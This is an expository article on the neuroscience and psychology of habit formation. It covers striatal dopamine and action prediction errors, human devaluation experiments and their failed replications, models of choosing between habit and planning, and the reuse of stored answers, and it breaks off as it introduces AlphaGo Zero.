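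Mice need the tail of the striatum to do this task well. Silencing it with a drug made trained mice worse at choosing the right port, while using the same drug in the dorsomedial striatum (DMS) did not. Before training other mice, the researchers destroyed the dopamine cells that supply the tail. These mice learned more slowly and never became as accurate, although they moved between the ports as quickly as mice with those cells intact.

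The team measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, even when the mouse was just exploring an open arena. Playing the sounds in the arena produced no significant response.

The dopamine response to the same turn shrank as the mice learned the task, which suggests that it is a prediction error rather than a signal that accompanies every turn. Their movements changed with practice too, but the decline remained after the researchers accounted for speed and turning angle. The response was also smaller on average when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound.

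In a more direct test, after 150 trials, the researchers replaced the sound for one side with white noise, so the mouse had to make a familiar turn in response to an unfamiliar cue. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose at the time of the turn. In the ventral striatum, the response to the new cue was smaller than to the old one, as expected of a reward prediction signal.

Changing the reward made no such difference in the tail. A correct choice usually earned 2 microlitres of water, but on some trials the mouse unexpectedly got 6, and on others it got none. Neither change significantly affected the dopamine signal in the tail, although both affected the signal in the ventral striatum. In another version, one port reliably gave 6 microlitres while the other still gave 2, and the signal in the tail did not depend on which port the mouse was heading for.

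These results show that the signal behaves like an action prediction error, but not that mice learn from it. To test that, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain while the mouse was at the central port. They did this only on trials where the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that side. They were no more likely to turn that way on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine seems to have changed what they learned rather than directly causing the turn.

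Releasing dopamine in the tail of the striatum when the mouse reached the water port had no significant effect, and neither did releasing it in the ventral striatum at the moment of choice. Mice did not seek out or avoid a place where the tail of the striatum was stimulated. It therefore seems unlikely that they repeated the turn because the stimulation felt rewarding.

The mice's own dopamine had a similar effect. After a larger dopamine response in the tail of the striatum, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice on the next trial, and it took a more similar path to the port. The analysis of repeated choices included only four mice and the analysis of paths only six, so the stimulation experiment is the stronger evidence.

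### Why repetition needs reward to start with

An untrained mouse that hears a high tone turns left about half the time. H for each direction then stays around 0.5, and repetition alone keeps the choice random. Greenstreet and colleagues simulated the task and likewise found that an animal that learned only from action prediction errors never learned which port to choose. One that learned only from reward did learn, and one that used both learned faster.

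In the simulation, the connections trained by reward gradually weakened once the rewards were no longer surprising, which left the part trained by repetition in control. Something similar seems to happen in mice. Silencing output cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on choices early in training. The effect began to increase consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time, and was largest in experts. On this evidence, reward selects the action and repetition then helps to store it.

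Greenstreet and colleagues cite research showing that learned associations stored in the matching part of the primate brain, the tail of the caudate, lasted more than 100 days without reward. That stability is useful when the world is also stable, because one bad day does not erase something that has worked for months.

It is less certain how far these results apply to habits in general. Greenstreet and colleagues report no devaluation test, so it is unclear whether their trained mice had a habit in the usual sense, though their theory predicts that the mice would ignore devaluation.

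The recording location also matters, because the team found dopamine responses to reward in the posterior DLS, just in front of the tail. They left out eight mice because recordings aimed at the tail showed reward responses as well. The team imaged the brains of six of the eight and found that the recording fibre had missed the tail in every one. Without that check, the exclusions would be a serious problem, because the theory says reward responses should be absent in the tail.

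Several laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as a puff of air or a loud noise. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat in the same mice that showed the action signal, and they suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals.

Evidence from the DLS, where damage disrupts habits in rats, is mixed. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found that dopamine in the DLS most closely resembled errors in predicting the value of an action, the r − Q of the value account. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* also modelled the DLS response to an outcome as a reward prediction error, with the expected reward based only on the stimulus. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that the DLS also has prominent movement-related dopamine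 signals, some of them in mice moving with no reward on offer, and suggest that these could be action prediction errors. The DLS may well receive both kinds of signal.

A dopamine signal that does not depend on reward may have nothing to do with habit. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats pairs of neutral cues, with A always followed by B and C by D. The rats got no food and had no task. At first, dopamine rose at every cue in both the dorsomedial striatum (DMS) and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. This response then declined more for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C. When the researchers played the pairs in reverse order to another group of rats, the accumbens response to B and D returned. Dopamine may therefore signal many kinds of surprise, including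 unexpected actions.

Reward can also affect a habit after the animal has settled on an action. *Sequence termination cues drive habits via dopamine-mediated credit assignment* describes two tasks in which animals pressed a lever five times for a reward. The lever slid into the box at the start of the sequence in one task and withdrew at the end, just before the reward, in the other. Only the cue at the end made the animals less sensitive to devaluation. Both tasks required the same number of presses, so the number of repetitions is unlikely to explain the difference.

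Bouton's tone experiments pose a similar problem, because rats with the same number of rewarded presses did not all form a habit. A rule that only counts repetitions cannot explain this without another factor, such as attention, which Bouton proposes.

### Ten weeks of dopamine recordings

Both accounts predict that dopamine signals will change as a habit forms. Many researchers had also expected the important signals to shift between regions, from the ventral to the dorsal striatum and from the DMS to the DLS. *Striatal dopamine signals are region specific and temporally stable* (van Elzelingen et al., 2022) tested this in rats that learned a sequence of actions over ten weeks. The team could measure dopamine second by second in all three regions at once, according to Neuroscience News' *A Yet Unknown Neural Mechanism of Habit Formation Identified*.

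Dopamine signals stayed stable in every region throughout training. Signals in the DLS and the ventral striatum did not differ between rats that formed a habit and rats that did not.

This is hard to explain on the repetition account. If dopamine in the DLS carried an action prediction error, it should have declined as the sequence became familiar and been lower in the habitual rats. The study does not directly contradict Greenstreet and colleagues, because it did not cover the tail of the striatum. The decline might also have ended too early to be noticeable. In the worked example, 90 per cent of it happens within the first 22 repetitions, which would be a very small part of ten weeks.

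The rats' dopamine signals differed in the dorsomedial striatum (DMS), the region that lesion studies link to goal-directed action. In habitual rats, dopamine there increased as they started the sequence and decreased as they completed it, while the other rats showed the opposite pattern. When van Elzelingen and colleagues stimulated dopamine release in the DMS, habits formed sooner.

A second team, Seiler, Cosme and colleagues (2022), reached a similar conclusion about the DMS in *Dopamine signaling in the dorsomedial striatum promotes compulsive behavior*. They trained mice on an interval schedule, after which some kept seeking the reward even when it came with punishment. Dopamine signals in the DMS predicted which mice would do so. Boosting the signals made this persistence develop faster, and inhibiting them slowed it. Persisting despite punishment differs from ignoring devaluation,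 but together the two studies make it less likely that the result is due to chance.

Neither result fits the simple view that dopamine in the DMS trains goal-directed actions and dopamine in the DLS trains habits. The DMS may help determine whether a habit forms without storing it.

### Can one system do both?

Some researchers doubt that habits need their own learning system. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an animal that works out the value of each action by looking a few steps ahead and adding a stored value for everything beyond that. In the habit simulations, the calculation came to this:

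Value of action = r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.81r₂ + 0.73V

The first three terms are the rewards the simulated animal expects from this action and the next two, with later rewards counting for less. V is the stored long-run value of the situation it expects to be in after those three actions. It learns this value from reward prediction errors. Three actions are just enough for the animal to go to the lever, go to the food tray and eat.

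Okitsu and Sakai trained the simulated animal for 1 to 40 half-hour sessions on an interval schedule, then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1. The longer the training, the less this change reduced the animal's responding. The same happened when they froze all learning after training, so the effect did not depend on learning during the test.

They attribute the result to how quickly the parts develop. The simulated animal learns what follows each action in relatively few sessions, but V takes much longer because it has to predict distant rewards. As training continues, V makes up a larger share of the total, so the balance shifts from planning toward habit without anyone having to adjust it. Devaluation immediately changes the rewards that the simulated animal foresees but not V, so it affects the total less as V's share grows.

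The model still depends on some choices by its makers. They fixed how far ahead it looks, which affects the balance, and tuned the penalties for moving around to give plausible response rates. It is also purely a simulation. But it shows that growing insensitivity to devaluation is not, by itself, evidence of a separate habit system or of learning by repetition.

The lesion results are compatible with the model, since damage in one place could impair looking ahead and damage in another could impair the stored value. Okitsu and Sakai have not yet matched these parts of the model to regions of the striatum. The stimulation experiment in the tail is harder to explain with the model. The mice neither sought nor avoided the extra dopamine, but it made them more likely to repeat a choice. It is not obvious how a model that learns to act only from the value of outcomes could produce this effect.

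## Do people form habits as rats do, and how long does it take?

Long training makes a rat keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Until 2009, nobody had shown this in people. Psychologists had studied many skills that people learn gradually through practice, and often called them habits, but had not tested whether people would stop using them once the outcome lost its value.

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for 32 hungry volunteers in a brain scanner. When one abstract pattern was on the screen, pressing a certain button could earn M&Ms, and when another was on the screen, a different button could earn corn chips. The volunteers could press as often as they liked, but snacks came on an interval schedule, with one becoming available every 10 seconds on average. One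 group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other had four sessions a day for three days. Each volunteer then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back into the scanner for three minutes in which pressing earned no snacks.

Volunteers trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were tired of than for the other snack. Those trained for three days pressed about equally for both. In the three-day group, the right posterior putamen also responded more strongly to the patterns in the last two sessions than in the first two. The putamen corresponds roughly to the dorsolateral striatum (DLS) in rats, so the brain activity, like the behaviour, seemed to match the animal research.

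The brain result is less conclusive than the behavioural one. The final test was too short to give usable scans, so the increase in putamen activity was measured only during training, when the volunteers still wanted both snacks. When Tricomi and colleagues compared the three-day group directly with the one-day group, they found a difference in the left temporal lobe but none in the putamen. Other effects of three days' practice, such as growing familiarity with the patterns, might also explain the increase.

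### Failed replications

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some had 6 practice trials and others 99. The researchers then disconnected the equipment from one wrist and told the students. Those with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. A second experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks, and a third asked people to respond for some rewards and hold back for others.

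The last two experiments copied the snack task as closely as possible, with 64 people in one and 51 in the other. The three-day groups pressed about 8,600 and 11,400 times on average during training, compared with about 1,900 and 2,100 for the one-day groups. In both experiments, people pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, regardless of how long they had trained. Statistical comparisons favoured no effect of training length by nearly four to one in each experiment.

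One difference in procedure might matter. In the replications, the experimenters told people at the start of every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they didn't want any more snacks. In the original, volunteers heard this only on the first day, which was the day of the test for one group and two days before it for the other. The daily reminder may have kept people in the replications goal-directed. The one-day group in the original may also have adjusted better because they had just heard the instruction, rather than because they had practiced less. De Wit and colleagues suspect that the difference in procedure is minor.

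Two more teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of extra training. Pool's team tested people in several laboratories, and Gera's tested people in a scanner. Both found that most people had not adjusted their pressing at all, even after only one day of training. In Pool's data, about two thirds pressed roughly equally for both snacks, while the other third adjusted enough to make the average look goal-directed. Both teams concluded that one day of the task is enough to form a habit in most people, which leaves little for further training to add.

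### Did the reward lose its value?

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that the snacks had not fully lost their value, so they repeated the experiment with pictures of gold and diamonds, which were worth money. After training, they told participants that collecting one of the two would now lose them money. Participants might have wanted to save a snack for later, but they had no such reason to collect a picture that lost them money.

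The analysis included 107 people, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Extra training again did not make responding more habitual. This time, 71 people clearly cut back on pressing for the outcome that now cost money, and most of the others cut back somewhat. The proportion who clearly cut back was higher after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55). One day of training does not seem to have been enough to make most people habitual, since most of the one-day group clearly cut back.

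When the team reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera, weaker devaluation correlated only modestly with continued pressing (0.20 and 0.28). Weak devaluation therefore probably explains some of the apparent habits, but perhaps not all of them. The threat of losing money could also make people pay more attention to what they are doing, so they might stop a habit that costs them money but not one that only earns them an unwanted crisp.

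In a related 2025 study, Eder and colleagues tested how cues influence choices without long practice. Reviewers had approved the study plan before the researchers tested the 41 participants. Participants playing stockbrokers learned which company symbol went with which currency, and then separately learned which button earned each currency. When a symbol appeared, they tended to press the button that earned the matching currency, even though they had never practised that symbol and button together. The researchers then made one currency worthless, and its symbol no longer had this effect.

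Activity fell in the putamen and in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region thought to help determine how much mental control a situation deserves. The team had expected cingulate activity to rise because they thought people would be suppressing an urge to press the button. The drop suggests that the urge itself had weakened. A response that a cue seems to trigger automatically can therefore still depend on what the outcome is worth, although this experiment did not test whether this holds after thousands of repetitions.

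*Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, a review by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, adds that people may fail to adjust because they are confused or have not learned what each action leads to. *Kicking the habit* (2018) describes other cases in which people's behaviour had seemed habitual, but further tests showed that they knew enough about the outcomes to have been acting deliberately.

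Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of this problem in a large imaging study, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*. They trained 199 people, including 55 psychiatric patients, to swipe one way for silver coins and the other way for gold. After devaluing one kind of coin, they let participants choose directly between the two and excluded the few who did not clearly prefer the one that still had value. Of the 108 healthy people in the main analysis, 53 still did not clearly favour the valuable coin when they had to swipe for it.

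Activity in the left posterior putamen during training, before the devaluation, predicted a person's group with 63 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The method also did better than chance on 36 other healthy people and on the patients.

But people who kept swiping for the devalued coin also tended to know less about which swipe earned which coin. Someone who wants gold but has forgotten which way to swipe for it would look habitual in this test. The activity in the putamen seems to reflect a real difference in how people learn, but part of that difference may be how well they learn the results of their actions.

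### Responding before there is time to think

Another possibility is that people do form habits in these experiments but have time to correct themselves. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) had 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After 4,000 trials over four days, the researchers swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, participants showed no sign of a habit. They needed an average of 44 trials to learn the new arrangement, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old one.

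The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared 0 to 1.2 seconds before the fourth tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, participants could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key for the swapped symbols. With more time, they usually pressed the new key. In the first 0.3 seconds after an accurate response became possible, they pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after hardly any.

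Hardwick and colleagues propose that people automatically prepare the old response when they see the symbol, then replace it with the correct one a moment later. They make whichever response is ready when they have to move. Similarly, the driver who turned towards her old office might have caught her mistake if a red light had stopped her at the church.

Another 14 people practised for 20 days, completing 20,000 trials. Their rate of these errors was about 10 percentage points higher in the same time window. In the researchers' model, the extra practice let people prepare the old response sooner, so it was ready for longer before the correct one replaced it, but the habit itself did not get stronger. The researchers could not rule out the alternative, that a habit gradually strengthens and triggers the old response on more and more trials.

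*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar result from a different task. When people had to switch between two sets of learned responses, those with more training favoured the more practised set more strongly than those with moderate training. The difference appeared in responses made after about 0.5 to 1 second and had largely disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds. If extra training had simply tired people or weakened their deliberate control, they should have been less flexible in their slower responses too.

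These experiments made the old response wrong, whereas the rat experiments made its outcome unwanted. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the two kinds of test in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*. Two groups, of 29 and 28 people, did the same 1,440 training trials over six days. Then, under the same time pressure, one group had to stop responding for outcomes they no longer wanted, and the other had to swap some of their learned responses.

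In the group that had to swap responses, errors in which people gave the old response fell by 19 percentage points when preparation time increased from 0.2–0.5 to 0.5–0.8 seconds. In the devaluation group, people correctly withheld the response about 83 per cent of the time even with the least preparation time, and did no better with more. They did improve slightly with extra time on a measure that also accounted for how often they responded for the outcome they still wanted.

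One reason may be that rushed people sometimes do nothing. With the shortest preparation times, participants failed to respond about a fifth of the time when they should have. In the devaluation test, doing nothing was the correct response to an unwanted outcome, so failing to respond could have hidden a habit. Rafei and colleagues also had no group with shorter training, so they could not test how practice affected the results.

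The evidence that people can learn fast, automatic responses within four days is good. There is much less evidence that these responses survive devaluation.

### Switching away from a practised response

Response-switching tasks combine devaluation with a change of response, so doing nothing is never correct. Researchers can measure how much a practised response slows people down even when they override it. The usual measure is the switch cost, the extra time a person takes to replace the learned response with another.

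Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, used a game in which people fed cookies to two aliens. Giving a cookie to the alien that liked it earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, while giving it to the other alien earned a coin worth 5. Over three days, two of the four cookies appeared several times as often as the others. The researchers then told players that one of the rewards, such as gold, was now worth nothing, so the better choice for cookies that had earned gold was the alien that gave 5 points. Players had 0.6 seconds to choose.

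Michiels and colleagues recruited 33 people for an imaging experiment and analysed 28. In training, players were faster and more accurate with the cookies they saw more often. When they had to switch, their performance dropped more on those cookies than on the less practised ones. Michiels and colleagues attribute this larger drop to habit. Animal researchers set a stricter standard, under which the well-practised subject has to perform worse than the less practised one. People may also simply have had more speed to lose on the cookies they knew best.

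During training, the posterior putamen was more active for the more practised cookies, and the posterior caudate and parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active for the less practised ones. This is similar to the division between the DLS and the dorsomedial striatum (DMS) in rats. The putamen result appeared only when the researchers restricted their analysis to the striatum. Activity in the left posterior putamen also correlated positively with switch costs (r = 0.48), but the correlation was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of brain regions tested.

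In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 26 people and analysed data from 25. They applied magnetic pulses over the left premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, in a pattern intended to reduce its activity. The same people had a sham treatment in a separate session. Players were more accurate with the real treatment, both in training and after devaluation, for both kinds of cookie. Their speed did not change significantly.

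The team suggest that the pulses suppressed habits and encouraged people to choose more deliberately. An effect limited to the well-practised cookies would have been better evidence for this. The researchers acknowledge that a general improvement could also come from better attention or motivation. The experiment indicates that stimulating the premotor cortex can affect performance in this game, but it does not show that this region has a special role in habits.

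It is also uncertain whether switch costs and errors under time pressure measure the same thing. Rafei and colleagues cite a study that measured both in the same people and found no correlation.

### How long everyday habits take

In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues published the study behind the popular claim that a habit takes 66 days to form. Each of 96 volunteers chose something healthy to eat, drink or do once a day for 12 weeks, always after the same cue, such as breakfast. They regularly rated how automatic the action felt. Many volunteers' ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The usual summary is that people took between 18 and 254 days to come within 5 per cent of their plateau, with a median of 66.

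Twelve weeks is 84 days, so the 254-day figure is a projection from a fitted curve. The median comes from the 39 volunteers whose ratings fitted the curve well, fewer than half of those who started.

The curve has the same shape as the growth of H, the tendency to repeat, in the repetition account of habits, where each repetition closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between H and its maximum. If H starts at zero and a person acts once a day, reaching 95 per cent of the maximum in 66 days means closing about 4.4 per cent of the gap each time. For the fastest person, at 18 days, the fraction is about 15 per cent, and for the slowest, at 254 days, about 1.2 per cent. Because people differ this much, 66 days is a poor guide to how long any one person will take.

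Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) studied records of people's behaviour instead of asking them how it felt. They used a computer model to predict each person's gym visits or hospital handwashing from the circumstances, and treated a habit as formed when the behaviour stopped becoming more predictable. Handwashing typically took weeks to become a habit, while going to the gym took months.

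Part of the difference may be how often people do each thing. Someone who goes to the gym three times a week has gone about 78 times after six months, while a hospital worker could have that many chances to wash their hands in a few shifts. If repetition builds habits, the number of repetitions matters more than the number of days.

These studies also use a broader meaning of habit than the rat experiments do. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who tries to enter his building through a door he has used for years, though he knows it is closed for renovation. His mistake is good evidence of a habit because it conflicts with what he wants. A high automaticity rating or a predictable gym visit is weaker evidence because neither involves such a conflict.

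Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, studied a situation like the professor's in an experiment. They gave people a cover for their house key, and after several weeks swapped it with the cover from another key. Someone who then reaches for the old cover is following practice even though they want to open the door. If researchers made the swap after different lengths of time for different people, tests like this could show when everyday practice starts to cause mistakes.

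### From childhood to old age

Goal-directed control appears later in childhood than habit learning, according to *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*. De Wit and colleagues cite research linking healthy ageing to less sensitivity to devaluation. Together, these findings suggest that people's reliance on goal-directed control increases as they grow up and declines in old age.

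A poorer memory for what each action brings could produce the same result, so this does not mean that older people form habits more easily. Rafei and colleagues describe a study with one day of training in which only the younger adults showed signs of more habitual responding under time pressure, and that evidence was tentative. In laboratory tests, people also usually learn something new, so the results provide little evidence about the habits an older person has practised for decades.

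Such long practice may change which parts of the brain a person uses. In 2007, Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed that the striatum is needed mainly while a person is learning a skill. Each time the striatum helps select the right response, areas of cortex that recognise the cue and areas that prepare the movement are active together, which strengthens the direct connections between them. Eventually the cortex can produce the response with little help from the striatum.

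Michiels and colleagues raise this idea because they saw no activity in the striatum specific to the well-practised cookies when players had to switch. But a scan can miss weak activity, and three days is a short time for such a change. When switching was slow, activity in the premotor cortex was also linked to activity in the putamen, which is part of the striatum, so the striatum may still have been involved. Hardwick and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how the brain makes actions automatic, and suggest that many studies have confused becoming skilled with forming a habit.

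The data on children and older adults support differences in planning between age groups. But claims that a habit keeps strengthening for decades, or that the striatum eventually becomes unnecessary for it, extrapolate from much shorter periods. The longest training in the controlled experiments here lasted 20 days, and Lally's volunteers recorded their ratings for 84 days.

An experiment by Du and Haith, which Rafei and colleagues describe, gives the best hint about the effects of longer practice. Under time pressure, people had trouble holding back well-practised responses only when they had learned the associations outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Years of practice may produce habits that a few days of training cannot. But the researchers did not control how people had learned those associations, so the experiment cannot show how many years the habits took to form.

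## When is a stored answer better than fresh reasoning?

A driver who turns left at the church out of habit avoids having to make a decision every morning, but she occasionally ends up at the wrong office. Whether the habit is worth having depends on how often she makes the trip, how much effort each decision would take, and how serious a wrong turn would be.

Suppose working out an answer takes 10 units of effort each time, recalling a stored answer takes 1, and learning it takes 200. Each use of the stored answer saves 9 units, so after 23 uses the effort saved exceeds the effort spent learning it (23 × 9 = 207).

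Stored answers can go out of date, though. If this one is wrong 2 per cent of the time and each mistake costs 100, mistakes cost an average of 2 units per use. The net saving falls from 9 to 7, and the break-even point rises to 29 uses. If each mistake costs 500, the average cost is 10 units per use, which is more than the 9 saved. Storing the answer then never pays, however often the question comes up. The general rule is:

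Uses to break even = cost of learning ÷ (cost of reasoning − cost of recall − chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake)

If the part in brackets is zero or less, there is no break-even point. With a penalty of 100 for a mistake, that happens once the stored answer is wrong 9 per cent of the time.

The example leaves out that fresh reasoning can also go wrong, and that nobody has to commit to one method permanently. An animal that has a stored answer and can also reason needs a way to decide which to use each time. In one theory, the decision depends on which answer is more certain. In another, it depends on whether thinking is worth the time.

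### Using the more certain answer

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain estimates the value of an action in two ways. It can plan by following a chain of expected events, such as a rat pressing a lever, a pellet arriving, and the rat going to the tray to eat it. It can also look up a stored value, which is a single number learned from reward prediction errors. Their model tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and the simulated animal uses the less uncertain one.

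Uncertainty here means not knowing an action's true value, which is different from risk. A rat that knows a lever delivers a reward half the time can't predict whether the next press will be rewarded, but it is certain of the lever's value.

Early in training, planning is more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. Once a rat finds food in the tray after a press, it can immediately work out that pressing is worthwhile. Stored values take longer to catch up, because the value of pressing starts to rise only after the value of going to the tray has risen.

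Both estimates become more certain with practice, but never perfectly certain, because the theory assumes that the world may change and that old evidence gradually loses its relevance. No brain can follow every possible chain of events, so planning requires shortcuts, and in the model each step of looking ahead adds some error that practice doesn't remove. Looking up a stored value doesn't add this error. After enough training, the stored value of pressing becomes the more certain estimate and controls behavior, which is how the theory explains why overtrained rats ignore devaluation.

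The theory also accounts for two exceptions. Rats with long training on two actions that earn two different foods still respond to devaluation. In the model, their experience is spread over more possibilities, so each stored value rests on less evidence. Rats also seem to keep adjusting their visits to the food tray after lever pressing has become a habit. The tray is one step closer to the food, so planning a visit involves less error. The evidence for the second exception is weaker, because the difference was significant only when researchers pooled the intact rats with two groups that had brain damage.

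Daw and colleagues kept the two systems strictly separate but acknowledged that this was a simplification. A planner could also draw on stored values, as in Okitsu and Sakai's later model. Brain scans of people making two-step choices counted against strict separation as well, because a signal in the ventral striatum that should have reflected only stored values reflected planning too.

A more basic objection is that the 2005 model doesn't explain why practice makes animals and people faster. In the model, the planner runs on every trial, even when the animal ends up using the stored value, so a well-practised response should take as long as a new one.

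### Deciding whether to think at all

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, raised this objection and proposed a different rule. In their model, the animal first checks its stored values, and plans only if the expected benefit is greater than what it would lose by taking the time.

Better information is only useful if it might change the choice. Suppose an animal is sure that option A is worth 6, while its experience suggests that option B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. B is worth 5 on average, so the animal would choose A. Finding out B's true value changes that choice only if B is worth 8, in which case the animal gains 2. The chance of this is one half, so the expected benefit of finding out is 1.

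Now suppose that finding out takes 2 seconds. If the animal normally earns 0.3 units of reward per second, it gives up 0.6 units during the delay, so thinking is worthwhile. If it normally earns 0.6 per second, it gives up 1.2 and should take A without thinking. With more practice, the animal might learn that B is worth between 4.5 and 5.5. No value in that range would beat A, so the animal no longer has a reason to think about it, even if thinking is quick.

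Keramati and colleagues simulated animals pressing a lever for food, with 40 or 240 training trials before the food was devalued. The time spent deliberating fell to zero after about 100 trials. After devaluation, the animal with 40 trials changed its behaviour immediately, while the one with 240 kept pressing at first and began deliberating again later in the test. By then its average reward rate had dropped because no food was arriving, so it had less to lose by stopping to think. The stored values of its two options had also moved closer together, which made it less obvious which was better.

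This model can explain changes in speed. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look one way and then the other, and they do this less with practice. In one experiment, people took longer to start responding while working out a rule than after they had found it, and they slowed down again after the rule was reversed. The movement took the same time throughout, which suggests that the extra time was spent deciding.

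The weak point of Keramati and colleagues' model is its assumption that planning always gives the right answer. At the start of an unfamiliar task, the stored values are useless, so under the model's rule the animal plans, but it doesn't yet know anything to plan with. Keramati and colleagues accept this, and argue that the problem doesn't last long because animals can learn a lot by looking around, and people by being told. The model also predicts that response time rises linearly with the number of options, whereas in experiments each added option adds less time than the last.

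Daw and colleagues' theory predicts that an animal choosing between two foods of very different value will stay goal-directed even after long training. But Keramati and colleagues predict that it will form a habit, because the better option soon becomes obvious. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

In both models, control of an action switches from one system to the other all at once, when one quantity overtakes another. That fits the sudden change that researchers at Johns Hopkins saw in individual mice, although Daw and colleagues note that the two estimates could also be blended gradually.

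Under either rule, a habitual animal can miss a devaluation until its action brings the bad food again. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, goal-directed control can then inhibit the habit. In the break-even example, quick feedback similarly limits the damage an outdated answer can do.

### From counting to remembering

People store the results of thinking, just as they store actions. A child who works out 2 + 3 by counting on her fingers will answer 5 from memory some years later.

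In 1988, the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed the instance theory of automatization. In this theory, a person begins with a procedure, such as counting, that works for any problem of a given kind. Each time they solve a problem, they store a memory of it and its answer. When the problem comes up again, they start counting and try to remember the answer at the same time, and give whichever answer is ready first. The more memories of a problem they have, the sooner one is likely to come to mind, until remembering is nearly always faster than counting.

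This theory doesn't require any estimate of uncertainty or the value of time, because whichever of the two processes finishes first determines the response. The drawback is that the person starts both, even when only one will be needed.

Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether statements such as A + 3 = D are true. Adults know the alphabet and can count, but they have rarely combined the two, so they start as beginners. At first they count through the letters (B, C, D), and each extra step adds to the time they take. After about a dozen sessions of practice on the same problems, adding 5 takes hardly any longer than adding 2. With letters they haven't practised, each extra step adds time again.

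Logan and Stuart Klapp later found that people could reach the same point in a single session if they memorised a small set of these sums by rote. This supports the idea that people need to have the answers in memory, rather than long practice at counting.

The theory also predicts that improvement follows a power function, with each further gain taking more practice than the one before. For example, if four attempts halve the part of the response time that practice can remove, halving it again takes 16 attempts in total. *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading, Spelling, and Math Learning Skill* describes a test in which 137 children repeated a task twenty times and improved much as predicted. When the items changed, the children slowed down a lot, but not quite to their original speed. Most of what they had learned was therefore specific to those items,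 and a little was more general.

Researchers disagree about whether adults remember the answers to small sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, argue that adults may still be counting, but too fast to notice. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* describes the same possibility in children, whose silent counting might become a quick mental scan along a sequence of numbers.

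In alphabet arithmetic, people slow down again when they are given new letters, which suggests they had been remembering answers, since faster counting should have helped with any letter. This evidence isn't decisive, because they may have become faster at counting only along the stretch of the alphabet they practised. The test is even harder to apply to ordinary addition, because every adult has met 2 + 3 thousands of times and there are no new single-digit numbers to switch to.

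A wrong memorised answer affects only one problem, but a fault in a fast procedure could affect every problem that uses it.

### Reusing earlier conclusions

Amortized inference reuses stored answers for related questions, as in Gershman and Goodman's experiment with the bribed officers. But even a sound answer may not quite fit the new question.

In 2018, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues published three experiments testing for this side effect. They asked people how likely a scene was to contain certain objects, given something else in it. For example, if there is a table, how likely is it that there is also something beginning with C? Some versions of the question mentioned likely examples, such as a chair, and others unlikely ones, such as a canoe. Both versions covered every object beginning with C, so the examples should have made no difference. But people gave higher estimates when the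 examples were likely, and lower ones when they were unlikely.

The researchers then asked a second question without any examples. People's answers were still off in the same direction if the question was related to the first, but the effect disappeared if it was unrelated. When people also had to keep something else in mind, the results changed in a way that suggested they were reusing a summary of their earlier thinking, such as the estimate itself, rather than every possibility they had considered.

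Errors from reusing earlier conclusions don't cancel out over many questions, as random errors tend to, because they are all skewed in the same direction as the earlier question. Dasgupta's dissertation, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, argues that errors of this kind reproduce several well-known human biases. A person could therefore be biased without following any faulty rule of reasoning, just by reusing sound conclusions on questions they don't quite fit.

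### Learning from one's own search

The clearest machine example is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how it learned using only the rules and games against itself.

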